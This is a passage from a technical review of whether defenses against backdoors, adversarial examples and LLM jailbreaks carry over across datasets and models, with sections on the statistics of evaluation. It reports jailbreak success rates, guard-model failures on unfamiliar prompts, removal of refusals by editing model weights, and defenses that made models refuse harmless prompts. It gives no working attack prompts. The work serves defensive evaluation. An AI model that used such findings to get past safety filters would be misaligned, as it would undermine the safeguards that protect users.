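Here $E$ is the number of experiments and $|D|$ the number of datasets. A lower score means more consistent results.

Suppose a defense leaves ASRs of 5% on MNIST, 25% on CIFAR-100 and 90% on ImageNet-1K. The average is 40, the three results differ from it by 35, 15 and 50, and the score is the average of those differences, 33.3. The worst possible score for three datasets is 44.4, which a defense gets if it stops every attack on two datasets and none on the third. Suppose another defense leaves an ASR of 60% on all three. Every difference is zero, so its score is 0, the best possible, although most attacks still succeed on every dataset.

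MADS also leaves out clean accuracy. Applying the formula to only the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K averages in the table above gives 3.5 for Trap and Replace, 10.8 for I-BAU, 14.8 for NAD and 23.5 for Metasift. The defense with the worst score is the only one of the four that left a usable network on ImageNet-1K.

In Abad and colleagues' results, only Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB have MADS scores near zero. They point out that none of the three succeeded on ImageNet-1K, where two destroyed most of the network's accuracy and the third didn't finish. MADS can show that a defense's results vary between datasets, but a low score has little value unless ASR is also low and clean accuracy is high.

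Wu and colleagues use a score that does include clean accuracy, the defense effectiveness rate (DER):

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{clean}})+1}{2}$$

The two differences are the amounts by which the defense lowers ASR and clean accuracy, as fractions of 1. A defense that changes neither scores 0.5, and one that reduces ASR from 100% to zero without lowering clean accuracy scores 1.

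This is a better measure of a single defense on a single dataset, but it is too lenient on hard datasets. A defense that made a network give the same harmless answer to every image would cut ASR from 100% to zero. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet's clean accuracy would fall from 93.7% to 10%, and DER would be 0.58. On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy would fall from 57.8% to 0.5%, but DER would be higher, at 0.71, because there was less accuracy to lose. Most defenses still scored lower on Tiny ImageNet, so the leniency can't explain the decline that Wu and colleagues found, and may have hidden part of it.

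Dunnett and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing the loss of accuracy by the accuracy before the defense. By this measure, the imaginary defense would remove 89% of the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 99% on Tiny ImageNet. They also report this loss separately from ASR, so a reader can tell whether a defense failed to stop the attack or reduced the network's accuracy too much.

### Would better settings have saved these defenses?

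Abad and colleagues ran every defense with the default settings in its official code. They acknowledge that this probably makes several defenses look less effective than they are, because their inventors chose the defaults for other datasets. A defense that needs a different learning rate on ImageNet-1K might seem not to work there at all.

The objection is strongest where a defense ruined the network, because the retailer would notice a clean accuracy of 0.1% and could try gentler settings. NAD may well then leave a working network on ImageNet-1K, but the backdoor might survive too. When Wu and colleagues varied NAD's settings on CIFAR-10, making the network match its teacher too closely greatly reduced clean accuracy, while a looser match left the Blended backdoor in place.

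Some defenses are also more sensitive to tuning than others. In the same CIFAR-10 tests, changing the settings of three pruning methods greatly affected both ASR and clean accuracy, whereas I-BAU's results changed little. This makes it less likely that a small adjustment would have made I-BAU work on ImageNet-1K, although CIFAR-10 results are only weak evidence for what would happen there.

When the backdoor survives, the objection is much weaker, because the retailer has no triggered images to tune the defense on. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that defenders can effectively tune only for clean accuracy. The retailer could plant a known backdoor in a copy of the network and tune the defense against that, but those settings might work only against that trigger. Holding back clean images for tuning also leaves fewer for repairing the network, which many defenses need them for. FT-SAM and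 NAD, for example, lost noticeably more clean accuracy when Dunnett and colleagues gave them fewer clean images.

Default settings are therefore a fair test of what happens when someone downloads a defense and runs it unchanged, though not of what an expert could achieve by adapting the same idea to a new dataset. Tuning every defense would also take a lot of computing time. Abad and colleagues' successful runs took more than 170 days of computing, and trying ten settings for each would have taken more than four and a half years.

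Some differences between results may also be due to chance. Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times for each defense, using BadNets on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but ASR varied widely for more than half of them. A difference of a few points in ASR, such as that between NAD and PDB on CIFAR-100, could easily reverse in another run. NAD's drop in clean accuracy from 62% to 0.1% is far too large to come from this kind of variation.

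### Comparisons of defenses against adversarial examples

The RobustBench leaderboard for adversarial examples excludes defenses that behave randomly, but an older comparison includes them. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) tested 15 attacks against eight networks on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet. Seven of the eight networks on each dataset had a defense.

Adversarial training with PGD gave the most robust networks on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, two such networks kept 56.8% and 48.3% accuracy under the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), while the next best kept 34.3%. On ImageNet, the most robust network was a ResNet-152 with feature denoising blocks, which its inventors had also trained against PGD. In the backdoor comparisons, by contrast, the leading defenses on CIFAR-100 failed on ImageNet-1K.

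The comparison by Dong and colleagues is good evidence that adversarial training as a general approach works on both datasets, but weaker evidence about any particular version of it. JPEG compression was the only defense they ran on both datasets, and even then the network changed from a ResNet-56 to an Inception network. They used networks that other researchers had trained and published, so they couldn't hold the network fixed and change only the data.

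On both datasets, defenses that behave randomly did well against attackers who see only the network's outputs and estimate its gradients by sending it many slightly different images. Random answers make those estimates unreliable. On CIFAR-10, a network that adds random noise and averages its answers kept 79.7% accuracy against one such attack, more than either adversarially trained network. But the advantage depends heavily on the attack. The same network kept only 48.6% against another attack that sees only the outputs but doesn't estimate gradients, and 23.5% under BIM with full access to the parameters.

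As with backdoors, the ranking of the defenses depended on the settings. One of the two adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 used TRADES, a variant that explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness. It was ahead of the other network at a budget of 0.05 but behind at 0.15. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend plotting accuracy across a range of budgets instead of reporting one number.

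The relative strength of attacks can also differ between datasets. Two newer methods for making adversarial examples that fool unfamiliar networks were no better than BIM on CIFAR-10 but clearly better on ImageNet. Dong and colleagues suggest that on larger images, BIM fits its changes too closely to the network the attacker practices on. A developer who chose attacks by their results on CIFAR-10 might leave out the newer ones and overestimate how well a defense works on ImageNet.

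### When the defended network meets new data

The comparisons so far mostly test whether a method works again when someone applies it to another dataset. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested whether networks already trained with a defense stay robust on a new dataset. Their five networks detect deepfakes, which are pictures of faces altered or generated with AI.

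Serrano and colleagues trained all five on FaceForensics++, which contains fakes from four methods, and tested them on both that dataset and Celeb-DF-V2, whose fakes come from a single, different method. The attacks were PGD, the one-step FGSM, and FPBA, which also manipulates an image's frequencies. All three had a budget of 9/255. They changed the dataset and the architecture separately, but the architecture they changed was that of the network on which the attacker practices. They did not test whether a defense that works on one detector also works on another.

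The table gives ASRs averaged over the five detectors and three attacks. In each column, the attacker practices either on a detector of the same design as the target or on the other four designs.

| Training | FaceForensics++, same design | FaceForensics++, other designs | Celeb-DF-V2, same design | Celeb-DF-V2, other designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| Against PGD | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
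| Against FGSM | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| Against all three attacks | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| Against all three, made on all five detectors | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Every version of adversarial training helped greatly on the dataset used for training. Training against attacks made on all five detectors also protected well when the attacker had developed the attack on a different detector design. On Celeb-DF-V2, nearly all the benefit disappeared, and the defended detectors in the table were fooled more often than those without a defense.

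Training against FGSM did the clearest harm. Serrano and colleagues also calculate the relative reduction in ASR, and by that measure FGSM training made the detectors roughly a third more vulnerable on Celeb-DF-V2. By the same measure, PGD training made them about 10% less vulnerable, although the average ASR in the table rose. It is therefore uncertain whether PGD training helped or hurt on Celeb-DF-V2, but it clearly helped far less than on FaceForensics++.

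ASR here counts every attacked image that the detector gets wrong, including images it would have gotten wrong anyway. The detectors make more mistakes on Celeb-DF-V2 even without an attack, so part of the 50% to 66% is ordinary error. Serrano and colleagues also made all the attacks on undefended detectors. An attacker with access to the defended detector could therefore have a much higher ASR than the 1.1% in the table, as was the case for Mądry and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 network.

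The low figure also depends on training against the attacks used in the test. When Serrano and colleagues left one attack out of training and then tested with it on FaceForensics++, its ASR was between 30% and 40%, even when training had included the same network design. On Celeb-DF-V2, it was between 56% and 73%.

Testing the detectors only on unaltered pictures from the new dataset, Celeb-DF-V2, would not have revealed the problem, because the defended detectors did better on these than the undefended one. Serrano and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine picture. The AUC was 79.8% after ordinary training and between 81.7% and 82.9% after the various kinds of adversarial training.

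## Language models: does a safeguard tested on one model protect another?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt worded to get an answer anyway. For jailbreaks, ASR is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. The list of test requests replaces the dataset, and the model replaces the architecture. But two language models can share an architecture and still differ in size, training data and how their developers taught them to refuse. A short, fixed list of requests or a small model with downloadable weights can be the equivalent of a toy dataset, because it takes little compute to test on but may not resemble what the defense will face in use.

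Even a single model's vulnerability to jailbreaks can vary widely with its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) gave Google's small Gemma 3 4B model 100 different system prompts, and the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 22% to 80%.

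Researchers testing a language model's safeguard need a judge to decide whether each attack succeeded, because a chat reply has no correct label to check against, as an image does. The judge is usually a list of refusal phrases or another language model, and the choice can make models appear to differ when they don't. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) used both kinds. The phrase list gave an attack success rate of 16.8% for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, while the language model judge gave 17.2% and 18.4%. The phrase list's figure for Llama-3.1-8B was higher partly because the list contained only straight apostrophes. It therefore counted 49 refusals written with curly apostrophes as successful attacks, nearly half of the successes it recorded for that model.

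### A fixed list of requests as a toy dataset

Many services put a guard model in front of the chat model to read each request and block harmful ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points.

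The lists' different mixes of harmful and harmless prompts can't explain Qwen3Guard's fall. The public list had 500 harmless prompts and the new one had only 10, so a guard that rarely blocks anything would look better on the public list. But even if Qwen3Guard let through every harmless prompt, it must have caught at least 85% of the harmful ones on the public list, and it caught at most 36% of those on the new list.

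Young suspects that the guards' training data included the public prompts. The new prompts also differ in style, so the guards may be worse at that kind of request, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. In either case, the best guard's score on the public prompts greatly overstated how well it would do on unfamiliar requests. A small drop in score doesn't prove that a guard is good, since it could do badly on both sets of prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B sometimes answered a harmful request instead of rating it.

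### The same defense on different models

HarmBench (2024) was an early attempt to compare many models and defenses on one test, with 510 harmful behaviors, 18 attack methods, and 33 models and defenses. *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later tested 19 attacks and nine defenses on 49 models. Defenses typically cut the attack success rate (ASR) by a third to a half. Small open models benefited more than large proprietary ones, partly because their ASRs were higher to begin with. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o had ASRs below 3% without any added defense.

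Averages like these can hide cases in which part of a defense does harm. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, compared two system prompts. A "role" prompt tells the model that it is a safe and harmless assistant, and a "task" prompt tells it that its task is to give safe responses. They tried each prompt alone and with three example conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. The table gives the share of safe responses when they applied six known jailbreaks to AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions:

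| Model | No defense | Role prompt | Role prompt with refusals | Task prompt | Task prompt with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 86.5% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 92.7% | 92.8% |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 84.3% | 94.9% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 92.6% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 79.0% | 94.6% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 93.1% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 52.0% | 90.8% | 77.6% | 77.4% | 61.5% |

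Each prompt alone helped in every row. Adding the refusals to the role prompt helped three models but hurt Qwen3-8B in both modes, making its defense 1.9 points worse with reasoning off and 13.2 points worse with reasoning on. A developer who tested both prompts together and then switched on reasoning would have a much weaker defense than the one they tested.

Wang, Yang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts. But their average gain of 2.2 points for role prompts excludes the reasoning mode, while their average loss of 8.7 points for task prompts includes it. When all five rows are included, adding refusals to the role prompt lowers the score by an average of 0.9 points. The size of the effect also depends on the list of requests. Adding harmless example conversations to the role prompt lowered the reasoning mode's score by 3.5 points on HarmBench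 and 9.4 on another collection, SG-Bench.

A defense built into a model's weights has to be trained again for every model. Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, did this for eight open-weight models from five families. Anyone who downloads such a model can edit its weights to remove its refusals. The defense trains the model to behave normally until someone makes such an edit, and then to give fluent but wrong answers to hazardous requests. Russinovich used one recipe throughout but generated new training data from each model. The table gives the share of answers with a fatal flaw after the edit, so higher is better for the defender:

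| Model | Without the defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.6% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.0% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.9% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.6% | 89.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2% | 72.6% |
| gemma-4-31B | 1.8% | 85.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6.4% | 61.7% |

The recipe raised the share on all eight models, by 7 to 84 points. On Qwen3.5-9B, it missed the 40% minimum Russinovich had set in advance. Someone who had tried only this model, the smallest and cheapest of the eight, would probably have given up on the recipe. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-14B did better than the 122-billion-parameter model. The 9B result also comes from a version that had completed only the first of two training stages.

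The Qwen3.8-27B result is the most informative because the model came out after Russinovich had finalized the recipe and the test set. The gain was 41 points, close to the 38 points for its predecessor of the same size. The method therefore worked on a model it could not have been tuned to, although the model came from a family already tested. Protection against more persistent attackers varied more. They could recover a fully usable answer on 8% of the test prompts for Qwen3-14B and 63% for Qwen3.5-27B, with 24 prompts per model.

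Tests of a defense on other models often use models similar to the original ones. *ReasoningGuard* (2025) presents a defense that works while a reasoning model generates its answer. The paper develops it on models derived from Llama and Qwen, and reports that it remained effective on three more. Two of those, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, are also Qwen models, so only Phi-4-reasoning belongs to a new family.

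### Choosing a source model by its behavior

Optimizing a defense separately for every model takes a lot of resources, so Helm and colleagues studied whether a defense optimized on one model (the source) protects another (the target), and how to choose the source.

Helm and colleagues used an in-context defense, which changes only the model's input text by placing one example of a harmful request and a refusal before the user's prompt. They collected 220 such examples from the replies of five models on which attacks rarely succeeded. For each of 23 source models, they tested all 220 examples against 99 attacks and kept the one with the lowest attack success rate.

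To measure how similar two models are, they sent both the same $m$ prompts and turned each reply into a list of numbers with an embedding model, which gives texts with similar content similar numbers. If $\mu_j(f)$ is the average list for model $f$'s replies to prompt $j$, the distance between models $f$ and $f'$ is

$$D(f,f') = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left\lVert \mu_j(f)-\mu_j(f')\right\rVert^2}$$

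Two models are close if they reply to most prompts in similar ways, whatever their architecture. Anyone who can send prompts to both can calculate the distance between them without seeing their weights. Helm and colleagues also converted the distances into low-dimensional maps, where similar models lie near each other.

They calculated distances between 82 models from 24 providers, and the models did not group strictly by company. One small group contained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Inflection 3 Productivity and GLM-5, which come from three companies and all have unusually low attack success rates.

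Next, they applied each source's chosen example to 30 randomly selected targets and ran 550 attacks. Their analysis covers the 51 targets that received defenses from at least three sources. For 30 of these, at least one source came from the same provider. The table shows how many more percentage points ASR fell when the defense came from the nearest source:

| Nearest source compared with | Targets | Phrase-matching judge | Language-model judge |
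|---|---|---|---|
| a random source | 51 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| a source from the same provider | 30 | 4.1 | 0.9 |

These gains are small next to the total effect. Under the phrase-matching judge, the nearest source's example lowered ASR on the 30 targets by 32.7 points, and an example from the same provider lowered it by 28.6. Under the language-model judge, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points. Most of the protection came from having any refusal example. Under the phrase-matching judge, examples optimized on a random source or on one from the same provider did no better than examples picked at random without optimization. The general method transferred, but optimizing the example added little unless the source behaved like the target.

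A shared provider was a poor guide to choosing a source. The nearest source did better than the same-provider source on 14 targets, did worse on eight and tied on eight. The median difference was 8.7 points where it did better and 0.8 points where it did worse.

The choice of judge affects the size of the gain more than its direction. The phrase-matching judge counts nearly every reply without one of 30 refusal phrases as a successful attack. Without a defense, the average attack success rate was 51% under this judge and 23% under the language-model judge. The two judges ranked the models similarly (a correlation of 0.87), and the nearest source's advantage was statistically significant under both. But an advantage of 0.9 points over a same-provider source has little practical value.

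The result also depends on how many dimensions the map has. Helm and colleagues chose the number by cross-validation, without using the target being scored, and got two for the phrase-matching judge. With eight, the advantage over a same-provider source would have been only 2.0 points, which could be due to chance. The advantage over a random source was statistically significant on every map they tried, with both judges.

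Three sources, chosen to represent the main groups of models, provided 93% or 99% of the ASR reduction from using all 23, depending on the judge. This comparison covers only the 15 targets that had received every source's defense. On those targets, giving every model the same single example would have worked at least as well as choosing the nearest source. The reductions were 28.2 and 27.6 points respectively when judged by phrase matching, and 15.0 points for both when judged by the language model. Nobody could have identified that example in advance, but its success suggests that a good example matters more than a close match between models. Helm and colleagues also see the quality of the examples as the main constraint.

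The defense also made the source models answer far fewer harmless prompts. On a set of 100, the share answered fell from 73% to 41% by phrase matching, and from 68% to 47% by the language model's judgment. On attacks not used in the optimization, harmful answers fell about as much as answers to harmless prompts. A tendency to refuse may therefore be most of what carries over from one model to another. If the retailer copied such an example into a customer-service chatbot, the chatbot might refuse legitimate questions, though perhaps less often than in this test, because the test's harmless prompts were worded much like harmful ones.

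### Filters outside the model

Like the input cleaners for image classifiers, filters that screen requests or replies should be easier to move. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested this with combinations of defenses. They measured protection on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and then applied the chosen combinations to GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They also switched to 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, only 13.5% of which overlapped with the earlier list. The table gives the average relative reduction in ASR over five attacks:

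| Combination | Vicuna and GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and replies, plus a safety reminder in the prompt | 97.4% | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Filters on requests and replies | 94.6% | 92.3% | 96.1% |
| Filters on requests only | 86.7% | 90.4% | 84.8% |

No combination lost more than 2.3 points, even though the models and most of the requests had changed. This is good evidence that the filters transfer to other models, but the five attacks stayed the same. Luo and Han had selected those attacks on models without added defenses, so the test does not cover adaptive attacks. Without a defense, the newer models rejected none of 250 harmless prompts. The first two combinations wrongly rejected 7% to 8% of them, and the third rejected 1.2%.

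A defense may transfer less well if the protected model has to carry out part of it. Niloy and Rahaman had each model paraphrase a request before answering it. This reduced ASR from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B but raised it from 50% to 60% on Mistral-7B. The increase is weak evidence because it amounts to two more successful attacks out of 20, and the scores come from the judge with the apostrophe problem. Shen and colleagues instead used Llama-3.1-8B to paraphrase requests for every model they tested, and found that paraphrasing was one of the most effective defenses. The difference in results may depend more on which model paraphrases the request than on which model answers it.

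### What remains hard to check

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and the confidence scores that a system can use to decide when to pass a question to a person. They used four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters and three sets of questions, for 12 combinations. They only partially evaluated two kinds of defense, cleaning the image and randomized smoothing, which averages results over randomly altered copies of the image. In the combinations they ran, smoothing appeared to withstand transferred attacks but failed against adaptive ones. They explicitly do not extend this result to untested models. A defense that fails on one model might still work on another, so their caution applies to the failure as well as the success.

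Outsiders can change only the text that goes into a closed model and filter the text that comes out, so they cannot test Russinovich's training method or any other defense that changes the weights. They can test filters and prompts, but a strong model may already resist attacks so well that a defense cannot measurably improve it. Luo and Han left out the leading closed models partly because attacks almost never succeeded in trial runs.

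The provider's own filters can also distort a test. Luo and Han note that providers may tighten them for accounts that repeatedly break the rules, so a tester's earlier attacks could change later results. Helm and colleagues excluded results in which a defense seemed to reduce the attack success rate from above 30% to exactly zero, because they took this as a sign that the provider had blocked the requests.

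Models also change faster than researchers can test them. Some of the versions Helm and colleagues used are no longer supported, so others may be unable to repeat the experiment, which took about 1.5 million requests and cost about $1,000. A company that uses a model through its provider may have to switch to its successor even if no one has tested the defense on it. The company can recalculate the behavioral distance for the new model with a small set of prompts, but the result can only help it choose which defense to try first.

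## What a set of tests shows about an untested network

A company that switches language models, or a retailer that applies a defense to a different image classifier, has to predict from settings where the defense worked whether it will work in one that nobody has tested. Simple arithmetic limits how much a run of successful tests can show.

### Counting settings instead of images

Imagine a large collection of settings that users might have, and a defense that fails in a share $f$ of them. A tester draws $n$ settings at random, and the defense works in every one. The chance of this is $(1-f)^n$. If that chance is below 5%, the tester would have needed a lot of luck, so it is reasonable to rule out that value of $f$. The highest failure rate that remains is

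$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a defense succeeds in every setting tested, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 95% after one success, 63% after three, 39% after six, and 22% after twelve. It takes 59 successes in a row to bring the limit below 5%. A single failure among twelve settings raises the limit from 22% to 34%.

These are upper limits, not best guesses. A defense that worked in all three settings where it was tested probably has less than a four in five chance of working in the next. A common rule of thumb gives four in five when nothing else is known, but most of the published defenses that other researchers attacked again turned out weaker than their inventors had reported.

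Durgule's robust accuracy of 68.2% was measured on 10,000 images, which gives it a margin of error of about 0.9 points. A million images would shrink the margin to 0.09 points, but the result would still describe one network on one dataset. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) makes the same point about comparing learning methods, where the sample size is the number of datasets, not the number of examples in them.

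Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, work this out for benchmarks that rank AI agents. They define reliability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. Leaving out some terms, it is

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MB}^2/n_b + \sigma_{MT}^2/(n_b n_t)}$$

for $n_b$ benchmarks with $n_t$ tasks each. Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance of the lasting differences, $\sigma_{MB}^2$ measures how much a model's advantage changes from benchmark to benchmark, and $\sigma_{MT}^2$ how much it changes from task to task. Adding tasks shrinks only the last term. In their data, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. They caution that this assumes the added benchmarks are about as informative as the first and cost nothing extra to set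 up.

A success also counts as evidence only if the attack was strong enough to reveal a failure. If the attack misses half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles, and twelve successes are consistent with a rate as high as 44%.

### Related settings count for less

Suppose a tester picks one dataset and tries twelve networks on it. If results depend heavily on the dataset, a success on the first network makes success on the second likely, so the second test adds little. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures this dependence. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, describe it as the share of the variance that comes from differences between the things measured, which here are the datasets. The average of $n$ equally correlated results varies as much as the average of

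$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$, twelve settings are worth about 1.8. Putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into the formula for the failure rate is only a rule of thumb, but it shows how quickly the evidence weakens:

| Successes, with no failures | Highest failure rate, $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.2$ | $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 63% | 75% | 86% |
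| 6 | 39% | 63% | 83% |
| 12 | 22% | 55% | 80% |
| 59 | 5% | 47% | 78% |

With $\rho = 0.5$, any number of networks tested on one dataset counts as at most two independent settings. Using more datasets is better. If results on different datasets are unrelated, four networks on each of three datasets count as about 4.8 independent settings, or 1.6 per dataset. The limit is then about 46%, compared with 80% for twelve networks on one dataset.

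Few papers test a defense in enough settings to estimate $\rho$, but language model benchmarks give an idea of how much tests can overlap. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, examined a leaderboard with six scores for each of 4,576 models. By their measure, which differs from the formula above, the six scores carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Two of the six tests rank the models almost identically. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that only 12 of 54 benchmarks could be selected before every remaining one had a correlation of at least 0.7 with one already selected.

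The names of test settings don't reliably show which ones are related. One of Sha and Zhao's benchmarks has 20 categories but is equivalent to 1.5 independent tests. Ding and colleagues' line drawings of clothing come from Fashion-MNIST but are nearly as easy to defend as MNIST digits, so testing a defense on both the drawings and MNIST would provide little more evidence about photographs than testing it on MNIST alone.

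### Nobody draws settings at random

All these figures depend on the assumption that researchers draw their test settings at random from those that users have. In practice, researchers choose small, familiar datasets, and networks for which code is available. Even Abad and colleagues, whose survey *SoK* criticizes this habit, concede that their own selection of defenses, attacks, networks and datasets could count as "cherry-picked".

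The problem is worse if researchers choose which settings to report after seeing the results. If a defense fails in half of all settings, a researcher who tests it in three and reports all three will have three successes one time in eight. A researcher who tests it in six and publishes only the best three will have three successes about two times in three, and readers can't distinguish that paper from one that reports every test.

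A defense's success on CIFAR-10 also should not count toward $n$ if the developer adjusted the defense until it worked there, since that success was bound to happen. Only results on networks and datasets that the developer did not use until the defense was finished should count. Russinovich's result on Qwen3.8-27B meets this condition because the model is newer than his defense.

The retailer also cares about one particular setting, not a random one. One success with a ViT on product photographs would be more useful to the retailer than five on digits, but there is no formula for how much more.

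With enough datasets, a tester can at least check whether the choice of datasets matters. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 data tables, treats its datasets as a sample from an unknown population. It shows that a benchmark's ranking of methods agrees better with the ranking for the whole population than with that of a second, independent benchmark of the same size. A tester could therefore split the datasets into two halves and compare the rankings. Poor agreement would be a clear warning, but good agreement would be less informative because both halves come from the same selection and may leave out the same kinds of data.

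### Is one defense better than another?

Papers more often claim that a new defense beats older ones across several datasets. Demšar warns that a higher average can mislead here, because scores from different datasets may not be comparable and one extreme result can dominate. In Mahmood and colleagues' tests, for example, the Odds defense gained 31.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 on Fashion-MNIST, so its average gain of 17 points is far from both results.

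The sign test counts wins instead of comparing averages. If two defenses were equally good, one of them would win on all three of the datasets tested a quarter of the time. So when Mosbach and colleagues found that adding logit pairing to half-strength adversarial training helped on all three datasets, the count alone was weak evidence. With six datasets, one defense would win on all six by luck only once in 32 times, which meets the usual 5% standard. Five wins and a loss would not meet it.

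Demšar prefers the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which also uses the size of the differences. The tester ranks the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the wins and the ranks of the losses separately. Demšar's example compares a decision-tree method with and without tuning on 14 datasets. The ranks added up to 93 for the wins and 12 for the losses. The smaller sum has to be 21 or less for significance at the 5% level, so the tuning helped. A large loss on one dataset counts for more than a small one, but it can't dominate the result as it can in an average.

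For more than two methods, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which ranks all the methods on each dataset and compares their average ranks. If it finds a difference, a follow-up test by Nemenyi shows which pairs differ. With $k$ methods and $N$ datasets, two average ranks must be at least

$$q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

apart, where $q$ comes from a table. For nine defenses on twelve datasets, the required difference is about 3.5 places out of nine. García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”*, present more powerful follow-up tests for comparing every pair.

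Comparisons on only a few datasets are rarely conclusive. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for classifying recordings of brain activity, compared ten models. On all 22 tasks, 15 of the 45 pairs of models differed significantly, but on five randomly chosen tasks, typically only 2 did. The ranking from five tasks usually resembled the full ranking, with a median correlation of 0.92, but the correlation was as low as 0.67 for some choices of tasks.

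These tests still require independent datasets. Russinovich's defense improved all eight of the language models he tried, which would happen by luck in one direction or the other only once in 128 times. But five of the eight are Qwen models. If each developer's models count once, he has four wins out of four, and the figure is one in eight. (The sign test ignores how large most of his gains were, so the real evidence is stronger than this.)

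### Separating the sources of variation

A defense's results can vary because of the dataset, the network, or the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting parameters and the order of its training data. A mixed-effects model estimates how much each contributes. For the robust accuracy $y$ on dataset $i$ with network $j$ and seed $k$, a simple version is

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + D_i + N_j + I_{ij} + e_{ijk}$$

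where $\mu$ is the overall average, $D$ the effect of the dataset, $N$ that of the network, and $e$ the variation between seeds. The interaction $I$ covers cases in which a network's effect depends on the dataset, as the ViT's did in Abad and colleagues' tests.

Hagmann and colleagues use such models to test whether a new method beats an old one across many training configurations, and whether the advantage depends on properties of the data. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates training seeds, test maps and evaluation noise for agents that learn to navigate simulated mazes.

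Once a tester has estimates of the variances, it is possible to compare designs before running them. Suppose that the standard deviations are 15 points for datasets, 8 for networks, 6 for the interaction and 3 for seeds. (These numbers are invented.) Twelve training runs can then give very different precision:

| Twelve runs | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 dataset, 1 network, 12 seeds | 18.0 points |
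| 1 dataset, 12 networks | 15.3 points |
| 12 datasets, 1 network | 9.3 points |
| 4 datasets, 3 networks | 9.0 points |
| 6 datasets, 2 networks | 8.6 points |

Repeating one setting twelve times is the worst choice, even though the results would look reassuringly consistent. The last design estimates the average over all settings to within 8.6 points, but it doesn't solve the retailer's problem either, because the result in one new setting would typically differ from that estimate by about 20 points. Even if the average were known exactly, the error would still be 18 points, because individual settings vary that much.

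Such models treat datasets and networks as random draws from a larger population, so biased selection is still a problem. Two networks are also too few to estimate how much networks vary. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses prior assumptions about performance to stabilize estimates for tasks with few questions, but Hardy and colleagues note that assumptions can't replace missing comparisons. They also warn against approximating scores with a bell curve when they are close to the minimum or maximum. Many defenses either work or leave the network with almost no accuracy, so their results form two clusters rather than a bell curve.

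### The average or the worst case?

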